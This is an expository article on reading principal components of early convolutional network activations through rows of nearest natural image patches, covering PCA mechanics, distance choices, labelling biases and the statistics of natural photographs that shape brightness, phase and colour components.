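# Interpreting Principal Components of Early Convolutional Activations with Natural Image Patches

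## First-layer activations and principal components

Each layer of a convolutional neural network applies a set of small learned filters at every position of its input and passes the results on. The first layer takes the image's pixels as input and produces a list of numbers for each small square of the image. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions along which a large collection of such lists varies most. In networks that classify photographs, the leading directions of the first layer often seem to represent familiar properties, such as brightness, the position of light and dark stripes, or the contrast between two colours.

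Interpretability research tries to explain in human terms what a trained network computes, and it has often described networks one filter at a time. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, argue for principal components instead, and interpret each one using patches of real photographs. Judging these interpretations requires knowing what the numbers in a first layer are and what principal component analysis (PCA) does to them.

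### From a patch to an activation vector

A filter is a small grid of numbers called weights. To apply it, the computer lays the grid over one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. In this field, convolution means repeating this calculation across the image to get one number for each position.

The chapter *Convolutions for Images* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* applies a filter with only two weights, 1 and −1 side by side, to a white image (pixel value 1) with a black band (0) down the middle. From left to right, the output is 1 where white changes to black, −1 where black changes to white, and 0 where neighbouring pixels match. If the image is turned on its side, the output is 0 everywhere, because the filter only compares pixels horizontally. So even this filter has an orientation,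 and the sign of its output shows the edge's polarity, meaning which side is light and which is dark.

A colour image has red, green and blue values at each pixel. A filter therefore needs a grid of weights for each colour, and the computer adds the three results into a single number. The standard example is AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) presented in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It won that year's ImageNet competition in sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. Its first-layer filters measure 11 by 11 pixels by 3 colours, so each has 363 weights. They move four pixels at a time. For an image 224 pixels wide, Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* calculates the number of positions as (224 − 11)/4, rounded down, plus 1, which is 54. With 54 rows and columns of positions, each filter produces 2,916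 numbers per image.

AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. A filter together with its output is a *channel* (many papers call it a neuron), and the square of pixels that a filter covers at one position is a *patch*. At each position, then, the layer turns one patch into 96 numbers, one from each channel. That list is the *activation vector*. In symbols,

a = Wp + b,

where p holds the 363 pixel values of the patch, each row of W holds the weights of one filter, and b holds the biases. Since 363 numbers go in and only 96 come out, many different patches share the same activation vector. Adding to a patch any pattern on which all 96 filters give zero changes the picture and leaves the vector alone.

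AlexNet then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a nonlinear step that replaces every negative number with zero. An activation vector can be taken before or after this step, and the choice matters. Before the ReLU, each channel is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. After it, the two-weight filter above would output 0 for both a black-to-white edge and a blank wall.

### Gabor filters and colour-contrast filters

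These filters start as random numbers, and training adjusts them until the network classifies well. Training on photographs produces fairly predictable filters. The textbook's chapter on AlexNet describes the 96 filters as oriented edge and frequency detectors alongside "color-opponent blobs". A hand-made catalogue of the early channels in InceptionV1, a later Google network, puts most of the first layer into the same two families.

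The striped filters resemble *Gabor filters*, which have alternating bands of positive and negative weights that fade out towards the edges of the grid. Each has an orientation (the angle of the stripes), a frequency (how closely they are packed) and a phase (where the light and dark bars fall within the patch). Shifting the phase by a quarter-cycle turns a filter that responds most strongly to a bar in the centre into one that responds most strongly to an edge there. A half-cycle (180-degree) shift reverses the polarity by swapping the positive and negative bands. Networks often learn Gabor filters in pairs that are roughly negatives of each other. Before the ReLU, such a pair is redundant because, apart from the bias, one output is the negative of the other. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so each channel keeps the half of the signal that the other loses.

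A *colour-contrast filter* has much less spatial detail. Its weights are positive for one colour and negative for a roughly complementary one. If the colours are blue and orange, for example, its output rises as the patch turns bluer and falls as it turns more orange. If the weights balance exactly, a grey patch of any brightness gives only the bias. Such a signal is usually called colour-opponent contrast, a term from the study of human vision.

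### Principal component analysis

PCA starts from a large sample of activation vectors. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), the workshop paper that grew into the 2025 article, Dey, Taylor and colleagues ran a million photographs through InceptionV1 and kept one vector from each. They picked the position at random because always sampling the centre would favour whatever usually appears in the middle of a photograph.

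1. Average all the vectors to get the mean, μ, and subtract it from each of them.
2. For every pair of channels, average the product of their centred values. The results fill the covariance matrix C, which for AlexNet's first layer has 96 rows and 96 columns. Its diagonal holds each channel's variance. An entry off the diagonal is positive if two channels tend to rise together and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.
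3. Find the eigenvectors of C, the directions v that C stretches without turning: Cv = λv. The stretching factor λ is the eigenvalue.

Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1, is a principal component with one weight per channel. The *score* of an activation vector a on a component v is v · (a − μ), which measures how far a lies from the mean μ along the component's direction. The variance of the scores equals the component's eigenvalue, so dividing that eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance the component explains. *It's a long way to the top (if you wanna biplot)*, a tutorial on plotting components, explains how analysts use these shares to decide how many components to keep.

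The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of largest variance among those at right angles to all earlier components. Keeping all 96 components only rotates the axes, so each activation vector exactly equals the mean plus the sum of the components, each multiplied by its score.

An example with two channels and a sample of four patches illustrates this. Channel L outputs the average brightness of a patch's left half, and channel R outputs the average brightness of its right half.

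| Patch | L | R | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly light | 8 | 8 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Evenly dark | 2 | 2 | −4.24 | 0 |
| Lighter on the left | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Lighter on the right | 4 | 6 | 0 | −1.41 |

The mean is (5, 5), and subtracting it leaves (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each channel has variance (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. The covariance between them is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. So C has 5s on the diagonal and 4s off it. Multiplying C by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back. Those are the two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 9 and 1. Dividing each by √2 brings it to length 1. (Much software divides by n − 1 and not by n when it computes C, which rescales both eigenvalues and changes neither the directions nor the percentages.)

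Component 1 is the sum of the channels and explains 90% of the variance. A person looking at the patches would call it brightness. A brightness score of zero means average brightness, here a level of 5, rather than black. Component 2 is the difference between the channels and explains the remaining 10%. It distinguishes edges that are light on the left from edges that are light on the right.

PCA makes the scores uncorrelated, but it removes only the linear relation between them. The scores in this sample are far from independent, because any patch with a nonzero score on one component has a score of zero on the other.

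It is also sensitive to scale. If training had doubled all of R's weights, the entries of C would be 5 and 20 on the diagonal and 8 off it, and the leading component would be roughly 0.40 of L plus 0.92 of R. It would no longer weight L and R equally, even though the photographs were the same. A different problem arises when two eigenvalues are equal, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane they span serve equally well as components. When the eigenvalues are nearly equal, a slightly different sample can rotate both components by a large angle. In either case, an interpretation of each component may reflect only an accident of the sample.

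The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, because if v is an eigenvector, so is −v. In the example, (−1, −1) would do just as well as (1, 1), and the evenly dark patch would then have the high score. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2008), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, write that textbooks and papers seldom mention this ambiguity, although it can significantly affect the conclusions people draw, and they propose a rule for choosing the sign. In Free Range Statistics' *Principal components and penguins* (2021), the leading component of some penguin measurements rises with body mass, flipper length and bill length, so a natural name for it is size. Just reordering the rows of the data can flip its sign, which gives the biggest penguins the lowest scores.

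For image networks, this means that a component running from dark to light is equivalent to one running from light to dark, so two networks can have brightness components with opposite signs without those components differing in meaning. The relative signs *within* a component do matter, and flipping the whole component preserves them. For example, flipping (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), which still represents a difference rather than a sum.

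### Directions, channels and tuning dimensions

In the two-channel layer, the difference between L and R detects an edge, though neither channel does so alone. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* makes the same point about real networks. Training optimises channels to be useful jointly, so edges may be detected by "some direction in channel space" rather than by a single channel. A single channel is a special case of a direction, with weight 1 on that channel and 0 on all the others. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) starts from this view of channels as directions. Some directions may make sense to a human observer even where the channels do not, and PCA is one of several methods for finding candidate directions.

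In 2020, Dey and colleagues gave two further reasons for distrusting individual channels. Some channels respond strongly to quite different kinds of image, and several channels tend to be active together for one property of an image. Both points seem right, but they count against studying only channels and don't by themselves favour PCA, which ranks directions by variance and ignores how the network uses them. One reason to study channels is that the ReLU acts on each one separately, so the channel axes are part of how the network computes, whereas an analyst adds the principal components afterwards.

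The 2020 paper proposed using PCA to find *tuning dimensions* automatically. In neuroscience, where the term originated, a tuning dimension is a property of the stimulus that accounts for much of the variation in the responses of a group of neurons. Recording from living cells is slow and expensive, and Dey and colleagues note that such properties usually become clear only over decades of trial and error. In an artificial network, anyone can record every channel's response to a million images. Researchers had already found some tuning dimensions in artificial networks by hand, such as the angle of a curve, which explains the responses of a whole group of curve-detecting channels in InceptionV1. The paper proposed treating each direction returned by PCA or a similar method as a tuning dimension, then identifying the corresponding property by visual inspection.

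A tuning dimension is a property of pictures, such as brightness, while a principal component is a list of channel weights. The two match in the two-channel example only because the sample contains four very simple patches. With real photographs, someone has to look at the pictures that go with a component and decide what changes along it. Dey and colleagues call this process subjective and warn of confirmation bias, because people more readily notice a change they already expect.

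Even when a component is labeled correctly, its share of the variance depends on the photographs as well as the network. If channels L and R stay the same but the photographs have steadier lighting and stronger edges, the activations might be (6, 6), (4, 4), (8, 2) and (2, 8). The mean is still (5, 5), but the covariance is now −4. The difference between the channels becomes the leading component, with 90% of the variance, and brightness drops to 10%.

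Training images shape the filters too. The textbook's chapter on AlexNet trains a version of the network on greyscale images of clothing, enlarged eightfold, and then subtracts the random starting weights from the trained ones. Ten passes through the data changed the first-layer weights by only about 4% of their initial size, but the changes clearly form smooth brightness gradients and broad oriented bars. They include no fine edges or colour blobs because the images had no fine detail or colour.

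Photographs affect the principal components twice, because the network learned its filters from photographs and the researcher runs PCA on its activations for a sample of photographs. Photographs contain light and dark patches regardless of the network, so a component of AlexNet's first layer that looks like brightness may reflect the photographs rather than anything specific to AlexNet.

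## Visual inspection: reading a component from its nearest image patches

It is hard to tell from a component's channel weights alone what kind of image it corresponds to. Dey and colleagues therefore choose points along the component and find the real image patches whose activation vectors lie nearest to each point. They place these patches side by side, in the order of the points, to form a *patch row*. A person then tries to name what changes along the row. For the leading components of AlexNet's first layer, the names are brightness, phase and colour contrast.

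### Building a patch row

1. Run the ImageNet photographs through the network and keep one activation vector from each, from a random position and before the ReLU.
2. Compute the mean vector μ and the principal components.
3. Pick a component v, find the lowest and highest scores on it in the sample, and space a set of target scores evenly between the two. A target score t corresponds to the target point μ + tv.
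4. For each target point, find the k patches whose activation vectors have the smallest Euclidean (straight-line) distance to it, and display them.

A target point has the chosen score on v and a score of zero on every other component. It represents an imaginary patch that is average on every component except v. Few real patches are that close to average on the other components, so step 4 selects the patches nearest to the target point.

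Suppose someone builds a row for the brightness component of the two-channel layer described earlier, in which L and R output the average brightness of a patch's left and right halves. The five evenly spaced targets are (2, 2), (3.5, 3.5), (5, 5), (6.5, 6.5) and (8, 8). With k = 1, the first two columns contain the evenly dark patch and the last two contain the evenly light one. The sample has no plain mid-grey patch for the middle column, so that column shows one of the two edge patches, which are tied at a distance of 1.41. The row runs dark, dark, edge, light, light, and someone who saw only this row might suspect that the component has something to do with edges. A larger sample would probably contain a mid-grey patch and remove the problem.

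Dey and colleagues put their rows in an online demo. It covers every layer of AlexNet, the residual blocks of two later convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), and ten layers of ViT-B/16, a transformer. The demo lists components in descending order of variance. For AlexNet, it also shows rows for single channels, made by the same procedure with a channel's axis in place of v. The menu offers 64 components, which is also the number of first-layer filters in the AlexNet distributed with PyTorch. The 2012 original had 96.

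### Splitting the distance

The choice of Euclidean distance has consequences that are easy to miss when looking at a finished row. Take a patch with activation vector a and score s, and write

a − μ = sv + r,

where r is the part of the deviation at right angles to v. Subtracting the target point μ + tv from a leaves (s − t)v + r. Since v has length 1 and r is perpendicular to it, Pythagoras's theorem gives

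‖a − (μ + tv)‖² = (s − t)² + ‖r‖².

The first term is the squared difference between the patch's score and the target. The second is the squared length of the off-component remainder, which equals the sum of the patch's squared scores on all the other components. Only the first term depends on the target.

Suppose the target score is 6. Patch A has a score of 6 and a remainder of length 4, so its squared distance is 0 + 16 = 16. Patch B has a score of 4 and a remainder of length 1, so its squared distance is 4 + 1 = 5. The row displays B because it is nearer, even though A has the column's target score.

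A is the nearer of the two patches only when the target exceeds 8.75. If A has the highest score in the sample, the targets stop at 6, so with k = 1, A appears nowhere in the row. The column at the top of the scale instead contains a patch that scores two units lower. A patch row can therefore leave out the patches that lie furthest along the component.

The order of the columns is more reliable than their spacing. Expanding the squared distance gives t² + ‖a − μ‖² − 2st. Since t² is the same for every patch, the nearest patch has the smallest ‖a − μ‖² − 2st. A high score s lowers this quantity more as t grows, so with one patch per column, scores never fall from left to right. They may, however, stay level for several columns and then jump.

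### Nearest patches and strongest responses

A more common way to explain a channel is activation maximisation, which looks for the input that activates it most strongly. Dey and colleagues could have looked for the patches with the highest scores on each component. They minimised distance instead because maximisation makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single component. In terms of the split, ranking by activation favours a high s and puts no limit on r, so A ranks above B. Suppose A is a vivid patch with strong stripes and a strong colour, which scores far from zero on many components at once. A viewer couldn't tell from A which of these properties belongs to the component.

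Maximisation also shows only one end of the range. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a channel's effect on a network's output is spread quite evenly over all inputs, and concludes that the highest activations are not enough to explain the channel. Showing the whole range seems at least as justified for a principal component, which extends in both directions from the mean and has no end that naturally means "off".

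Controlling the remainder makes the nearest patches less informative about minor components. Averaged over the sample, ‖r‖² equals the sum of all the other eigenvalues. If a component explains half the variance, its average squared remainder equals its own variance. If it explains 2%, the average squared remainder is 49 times its own variance, which corresponds to a length of seven standard deviations of its score. Missing the target by two or three standard deviations then adds relatively little to the distance, so the nearest patch is mostly the one with the smallest remainder, and a few nondescript patches can fill much of the row. This matters less for the argument of Dey and colleagues, which concerns the relatively few components of highest variance. But a dull row far down the demo's list may only mean that the remainder outweighed the score in the distance.

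### Ranking by score, by angle or after whitening

An analyst could instead ignore the remainder and display the patches whose scores are closest to the target. Patch A would then appear at 6, beside other patches that score near 6 but might look nothing like it. This display is worse for explaining a component at a glance, but it may be a better check on a label, because whatever such a mixed group has in common is a good candidate for what the component measures. For example, if the patches at the high end of a supposed brightness component vary widely in colour and texture but are all light, that supports the label. A row of nearest patches cannot provide this support, because the distance measure has already excluded most of the variety.

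Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The cosine between a patch's deviation from the mean and a component is s/√(s² + ‖r‖²). That gives 0.83 for A and 0.97 for B, so B again comes first. But a patch with a score of 0.5 and a remainder of 0.1 ranks above both, at 0.98, although it is almost indistinguishable from the average. All targets on one side of the mean also lie in the same direction, so they produce the same ranking. The row would repeat one picture for all the negative targets and another for all the positive ones.

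Measuring from zero instead of from the mean partly avoids this, because the direction of μ + tv usually changes with t. It doesn't help in the two-channel example, where the evenly light patch (8, 8) and the evenly dark patch (2, 2) lie in the same direction from zero. Their cosine similarity is 1, though they are the two extremes of the brightness component. Their Euclidean distance is 8.49. Real networks usually receive pixel values with an average subtracted, which places very light and very dark patches on opposite sides of zero. Even then, cosine similarity distinguishes white from light grey poorly.

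A third option is to whiten the activations first, rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance. Euclidean distance on the raw activations depends mostly on the high-variance components. In a row for a colour component, for instance, a patch of unusual brightness lies far from every target, while an unusual score on a minor component adds little distance. Whitening puts deviations on all components on the same scale, which can change which patch the row displays. Suppose scores on the chosen component have a standard deviation of 2, and the remainders of A and B lie wholly along a stronger component with a standard deviation of 8. After whitening, A's squared distance from the target at 6 is (4/8)² = 0.25 and B's is (2/2)² + (1/8)² = 1.02, so the row displays A instead of B. None of these measures is uniquely correct, but raw Euclidean distance has the advantage of using the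 same units in which PCA measured the variance.

### Synthesised images in the 2020 version

The 2020 workshop paper displayed optimised images instead of real patches, following the article *Feature Visualization*. A program starts from random noise and uses the network's derivatives to adjust the image, step by step, towards a chosen response. Dey and colleagues placed 32 evenly spaced points along each component. For each point they optimised an image so that, averaged over all positions, its activation vectors had the highest possible cosine similarity to the target.

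Images made by optimisation depend heavily on the optimiser's settings. When Dey and colleagues adjusted pixels directly, the results resembled noise. They got readable images by building each one from waves of different frequencies, all scaled to the same energy, and by shifting and distorting it slightly at every step. Matching the target at a single position gave less interpretable images than matching it everywhere. These choices may well be sensible, but they affect what a person sees, and it is hard to say how much of a pleasing texture comes from the component and how much from building the image out of waves.

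Phase is particularly hard to match when an optimised image has to match the target at every position. InceptionV1's first-layer filters move two pixels at a time. If vertical stripes repeat every four pixels, a filter centred on a light bar at one position is centred on a dark bar at the next position to the right. The phase has shifted by half a cycle, so the same striped filter gives opposite responses at the two positions. No ordinary image with stripes of this width can reproduce one phase at every position, so the optimiser can only produce a compromise. A real patch avoids this conflict because it only has to match the target at one position.

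Dey (2021), whose thesis *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* covers both stages of the work, calls the later method "simple and greatly improved" and credits it with making every layer of AlexNet open to study. Its simplicity is an advantage because a nearest patch comes from an actual photograph and anyone can recompute its distance. However, optimisation can approach a target that no photograph in the collection comes near.

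Earlier work also used activations to look up images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes a display by Andrej Karpathy that arranges a collection of images by their activations. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) rebuilt photographs by replacing each small patch with an average of the patches nearest to it in a network's feature space. Their search started from the activations of a real patch, whereas a patch row starts from a computed point that may not correspond to any patch, so even its nearest neighbours can be far away.

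### Brightness, phase and colour as opposite ends

In the 2020 paper, Dey and colleagues wrote that the positive and negative ends of a component represent "opposite concepts", with the mean activation vector in between. In a first layer before the ReLU, "opposite" has an exact meaning. Since a = Wp + b, a patch p deviates from the mean activation vector by W(p − p̄), where p̄ is the average patch. If the patch is replaced by its negative, with every pixel as far below the average patch as it was above, or the reverse, this deviation changes sign, and so does the patch's score on every component.

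All three kinds of reading fit this pattern. The negative of a light patch is dark, so a brightness row should run from dark to light. The negative of a blue patch is roughly orange, so a colour row should run from one colour through something near grey to its rough complement. The negative of an edge that is light on the left is an edge that is light on the right, so in a phase row an edge should fade towards the middle and return with its sides swapped. The edge's polarity reverses rather than the stripes gradually sliding. The 2020 paper describes such a switch from dark/light to light/dark edges along one direction in InceptionV1's first layer, and associates it with phase.

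Every direction in a linear layer, even a random one, has ends that are negatives of each other, so the opposition itself is not a discovery about the network. From a component, we can learn which opposition has the largest variance and whether a single name describes it.

For InceptionV1, Dey and colleagues listed seven names in advance: the frequency, angle and phase of Gabor filters, and contrasts of green with purple, orange with blue, green with red, and blue with red. They took these from the hand-made catalogue of the network's early channels. The catalogue is part of the same project as *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, which reports that the catalogue's two main families make up most of the first layer in every vision model examined. After fitting 16 principal components to the first layer, Dey and colleagues recognised five of the seven listed features, but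 did not find frequency or the contrast of green with red.

Brightness was not on the list, and it does not stand out in either family, although it can still emerge when many channels with slightly unbalanced weights add up. The 2020 images were also poorly suited to showing brightness, because cosine similarity ignores the overall strength of a response. Its absence from the 2020 results is therefore weak evidence against a brightness component in InceptionV1, and is not evidence about AlexNet.

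### Misleading rows

Properties with no necessary connection often occur together in photographs. In outdoor scenes, for example, the brightest patches are often sky, and sky is often blue. If a row runs from near-black to pale blue, the component may measure brightness alone, while the bright patches in the collection merely tend to be bluish. The distance measure helps in that case, provided that another component measures blueness. A blue patch then has a larger remainder than a neutral patch of equal brightness, so the neutral patch takes its place if the collection contains one. Alternatively, the component may combine brightness and blueness, because the two rise together in photographs and PCA captures such joint variation. Blueness is then part of the score, so the distance measure does not remove it, and the label "brightness" describes only part of the component.

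Brightness also limits texture, because pixel values are bounded. If they run from 0 to 1 and a patch has an average of m, its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). The standard deviation can reach 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only 0.22 when the average is 0.95. The lightest and darkest patches therefore look rather plain, whatever the component measures. Preferring patches with small remainders makes a brightness row plainer still, because strong texture produces large scores on other components. So a smooth progression from black to white without stripes is not evidence that stripes leave the score unchanged.

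Few patches have scores near the ends of a row. If a million scores followed a normal distribution, they would extend about five standard deviations either side of the mean. Of 32 evenly spaced targets, 14 would lie more than three standard deviations out, where only about 0.3% of patches fall. Nearly half the row would then illustrate that 0.3%, and the same few patches might recur from column to column. In 2020, Dey and colleagues tried spacing the points so that equal proportions of the sample fell between them. Most activations were at or near zero, so this crowded the points together there, and the researchers judged the evenly spaced version more informative. It probably is for seeing what the component does at its extremes, but it is a poor guide to what the component does for a typical patch. Printing the score and remainder under each patch would at least let readers see how far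 the patches are from their targets.

A person looking at a patch also sees things that the layer does not detect. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters leave at least 267 independent pixel patterns undetected, and 64 filters leave at least 299. In the two-channel layer, a patch that is light above and dark below gives (5, 5), and so does a plain grey one. If the collection contained many horizons, they might fill the middle of the row, and "horizon" would seem a reasonable label even though the layer cannot detect one. Showing several patches at each point helps somewhat, because a detail that varies among the patches in a column is probably irrelevant to the component. However, the patches may also share a detail because of how people tend to take photographs.

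### Confirmation bias and testable labels

All these ambiguities leave room for the analyst's expectations to influence the labels, a danger Dey and colleagues acknowledge in the 2020 paper. They printed every display that they had matched to a property, so that readers could disagree. Their expectations could still have affected the results in several ways. They had no numerical measure of whether a label was right, and they compared versions of their method by how well the results agreed with the properties they had hypothesised, so that agreement is partly a result of how they chose the method. The figures show only 6 of the 32 images along each direction, which the main figure's caption describes as "the most informative". With 16 components to search and four colour pairs that together cover most hues, even a careless observer would probably find some matches.

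The labels may still be right. The first layer is the easiest in a network to label because its filters are visible and their families are well known, and a row of patches that runs from black to white is easy to interpret. Rows in which two properties change at once are harder. The 2025 user study tested whether people could tell an ordered row from a shuffled one, which measures whether they see a coherent progression but not whether a particular name for it is correct.

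One safeguard is to have someone label the components without knowing which labels are expected. In the first layer, a better safeguard is to test the labels numerically. Adding a pattern d to any patch changes its score on v by v · Wd, regardless of the patch. An analyst who believes that a component measures brightness can therefore add the same small amount to every pixel and see how much the score changes, then tint the patch without changing its brightness and compare. In the two-channel layer, adding 1 to every pixel raises the score on the first component by 1.41 and leaves the score on the second unchanged. If a tint changed the score on AlexNet's supposed brightness component as much as an equally large change in brightness did, the label would need to mention color too.

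## Image statistics: the principal components of photographs without a network

Even if a component of AlexNet's first layer passes such a test, the photographs alone may account for it. One way to check is to run PCA on the pixels themselves, without the network. Each data point is then a patch's list of pixel values, and each principal component has one weight for each colour channel of each pixel. These are *patch components*, as opposed to the *activation components* that PCA finds in a layer's outputs.

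A patch component can be viewed without a row of nearest patches because its weights form an image. *A Tour of Visualization Techniques for Computer Vision Datasets* (Alsallakh, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) shows each component as two small images. One shows the positive weights and the other the negative weights with their signs reversed, so a contrast between orange and blue appears as an orange image beside a blue one.

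### Components of ImageNet photographs

Alsallakh and colleagues cut 3.1 million patches from random places in ImageNet photographs, each 11 by 11 pixels, the size of AlexNet's first-layer filters. They printed the 15 leading principal components of these patches beside the network's 96 filters. The components include two colour contrasts, blue–orange and green–violet, and AlexNet's colour filters largely show the same two. They compared the components and filters by eye and did not measure how closely they match. The striped filters match less well because they fade towards the edges, whereas patch components tend to spread over every pixel.

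The percentages that Alsallakh and colleagues report come from whole images, 50,000 ImageNet photographs cropped to the labelled object and shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. The first component runs from dark to bright and explains about 24% of the variance. The second contrasts a dark object on a bright background with the reverse, and the third contrasts the top of the image with the bottom. The fourth contrasts orange with sky blue and explains 3.3%, the fifth contrasts left with right, and the twelfth contrasts violet with green and explains 1.24%. Brightness, the polarity of light and dark regions, and colour contrast are therefore among the leading components of the photographs themselves, without a network.

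The order of the components depends on the collection of photographs. In Places365, a set of scene photographs, horizontal bands dominate the leading components, and green–violet is missing from the first 15. Alsallakh and colleagues attribute its absence to the rarity of violet scenes.

### Why uniform brightness comes first

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and Simoncelli and Olshausen (2001), in *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation*, show that the correlation falls as the distance between pixels grows. This is enough to produce a brightness component. Take a row of four grey pixels, each with variance 1, and suppose that the correlation is 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 at a distance of two and 0.729 at a distance of three. PCA gives:

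| Component | Weights on the four pixels | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49, 0.51, 0.51, 0.49 | 3.53 | 88.2% |
| 2 | 0.65, 0.28, −0.28, −0.65 | 0.31 | 7.7% |
| 3 | 0.51, −0.49, −0.49, 0.51 | 0.10 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 0.28, −0.65, 0.65, −0.28 | 0.06 | 1.5% |

The first component is almost uniform because when neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, their deviations add up under uniform weights and largely cancel under weights of alternating sign. An analyst might call the other three components an edge, a bar and a set of stripes, although they were calculated only from a rule for how correlation falls with distance, without any pictures.

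If all pixels have the same variance, the share of variance explained by a uniform pattern equals the average correlation over all pairs of pixels, including each pixel paired with itself. In the example this average is 0.88. Pixels in a small patch lie closer together in the scene than pixels in a whole image, so they should be more correlated, and uniform brightness should explain a larger share of their variance. The 24% for whole ImageNet objects is therefore probably well below the figure for 11-pixel patches.

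Preprocessing can remove the brightness component entirely. In *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014) describe the common practice of subtracting each patch's own average intensity, which gives every patch the same average brightness. PCA's usual centring instead subtracts the average patch from all of them. For colour patches, they suggest subtracting the average red, green and blue separately, which also removes any uniform colour contrast. A study that subtracts these channel averages from each patch cannot find a brightness component or a uniform colour component.

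### Why the other components look like waves

Mairal and colleagues ran PCA on 400,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from natural images. The components look like products of sine waves of different frequencies and closely resemble the discrete cosine transform, a fixed set of wave patterns that engineers use to compress images.

This happens because pixel statistics hardly depend on position within a patch. Random sampling from photographs is just as likely to pick a given patch as the one a pixel to its right, so the covariance between two pixels depends only on the displacement between them. Statisticians call such data stationary.

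Consider an endless row of pixels in which the covariance between pixels k and l is σ(l − k), with σ the same for displacements to the left and to the right. To test whether a wave cos(ωl + φ), with frequency ω and phase φ, is a principal component, multiply it by the covariance matrix. Writing d for l − k, the result at pixel k is

Σ σ(d) cos(ωk + φ + ωd) = cos(ωk + φ) Σ σ(d) cos(ωd) − sin(ωk + φ) Σ σ(d) sin(ωd),

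where the sums run over all displacements d. The last sum is zero, because the terms for d and −d cancel. What remains is the original wave multiplied by

λ(ω) = Σ σ(d) cos(ωd).

The wave is therefore an eigenvector, and λ(ω) is its variance.

The variance λ(ω) of a wave depends on its frequency ω but not on its phase φ. Two waves of the same frequency a quarter-cycle apart, such as a sine and a cosine, can be combined to make a wave of that frequency at any phase. PCA therefore returns a pair of waves for each frequency, but the data do not determine which pair. Simoncelli and Olshausen likewise write that sine waves are a valid set of components but need not be the only one.

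A single component labeled "phase" can distinguish two opposite phases, but representing phase in full takes a pair. A striped patch with contrast A and phase θ has scores proportional to A cos θ and A sin θ on the two members of a pair, apart from their arbitrary signs, so its phase is an angle in the plane of the two components. Sliding the stripes smoothly across the patch changes both scores.

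The function λ(ω) is also the image's power spectrum, which measures how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. In photographs, power falls roughly as one over the square of the frequency, so doubling the number of stripes across a patch cuts the variance to about a quarter. Components with broad patterns therefore come before those with fine stripes. A uniform patch is the limiting case of a wave with frequency zero.

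### Why small patches only approximate this

The derivation assumes an endless row. A real patch stops at its border, which cuts off part of each sum, so the sums no longer reproduce a wave's shape exactly. Mairal and colleagues stress that the result holds rigorously only in the limit of large patches, and that it is hard to determine how good the approximation is at a finite size.

The four-pixel example shows how large the error can be. If the pixels form a ring, so that the fourth is also a neighbour of the first, and the correlations at distances one and two stay the same, the variances become 3.61, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.01. The two middle components are a cosine and a sine with exactly equal variances. In the open row, their variances are 0.31 and 0.10, so PCA ranks one phase above the other.

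In larger patches, components of a given frequency come closer to forming equal pairs. The broadest waves pair worst because the patch fits only about one cycle or less. These components also have the most variance, and analysts are most likely to display them. In an 11-pixel patch, the first patterns after uniform brightness should be gradients with one light side and one dark side, rather than stripes.

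Two-dimensional patches have another source of near-equal variances. If pixels were equally correlated horizontally and vertically, a left–right gradient and a top–bottom gradient would have the same variance, and PCA could just as well return two diagonal gradients. In photographs, the two variances differ somewhat. The top–bottom contrast ranks above the left–right one in the ImageNet crops, and the prominence of horizontal bands in Places365 suggests the same asymmetry. The orientation of a patch component can therefore contain real information about a collection of images, even if its wavy shape does not.

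### The colour components of natural scenes

In colour photographs, the red, green and blue values at each pixel are also correlated. A brighter light raises all three together, so their sum varies far more than the differences between them. According to *Natural Image Coding in V1* (2008), Buchsbaum and Gottschalk had already used PCA to derive luminance, red–green and blue–yellow axes from natural colours.

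The largest of these analyses is that of Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026), in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes*. They combined five collections with 503 images and more than 225 million pixels, and left out images with man-made objects. For each pixel they calculated the responses of the eye's three types of cone, which are most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. PCA gave three components:

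1. L + M + S, an achromatic axis from dark to light.
2. S against L + M, roughly bluish against yellowish.
3. L against M, roughly reddish against greenish.

The first component, which is achromatic, has more than ten times the variance of the second. The second exceeds the third, L–M, by a still larger factor, so the L–M component has less than a hundredth of the achromatic variance. Belsten and colleagues rescaled each cone type by its average in the image before running PCA, so differences in exposure cannot explain why the achromatic component has so much more variance than the others.

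Simoncelli and Olshausen report that Ruderman and colleagues found the same three axes in earlier work, using logarithms of cone responses to scenes of foliage. The result seems fairly solid because it holds across different scenes and transformations. However, Belsten and colleagues excluded another large collection of natural images because its PCA statistics differed substantially from those of the other five, and they do not know why they differed.

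These axes are similar but not identical to the blue–orange and green–violet contrasts in ImageNet. A camera's red, green and blue values combine wavelengths of light differently from cone responses, and changing the combination alters the angles and lengths that PCA uses. Precise colour names for components are therefore hard to trust, since two analysts could photograph the same scene and name different colour components if one used RGB values and the other used cone responses.

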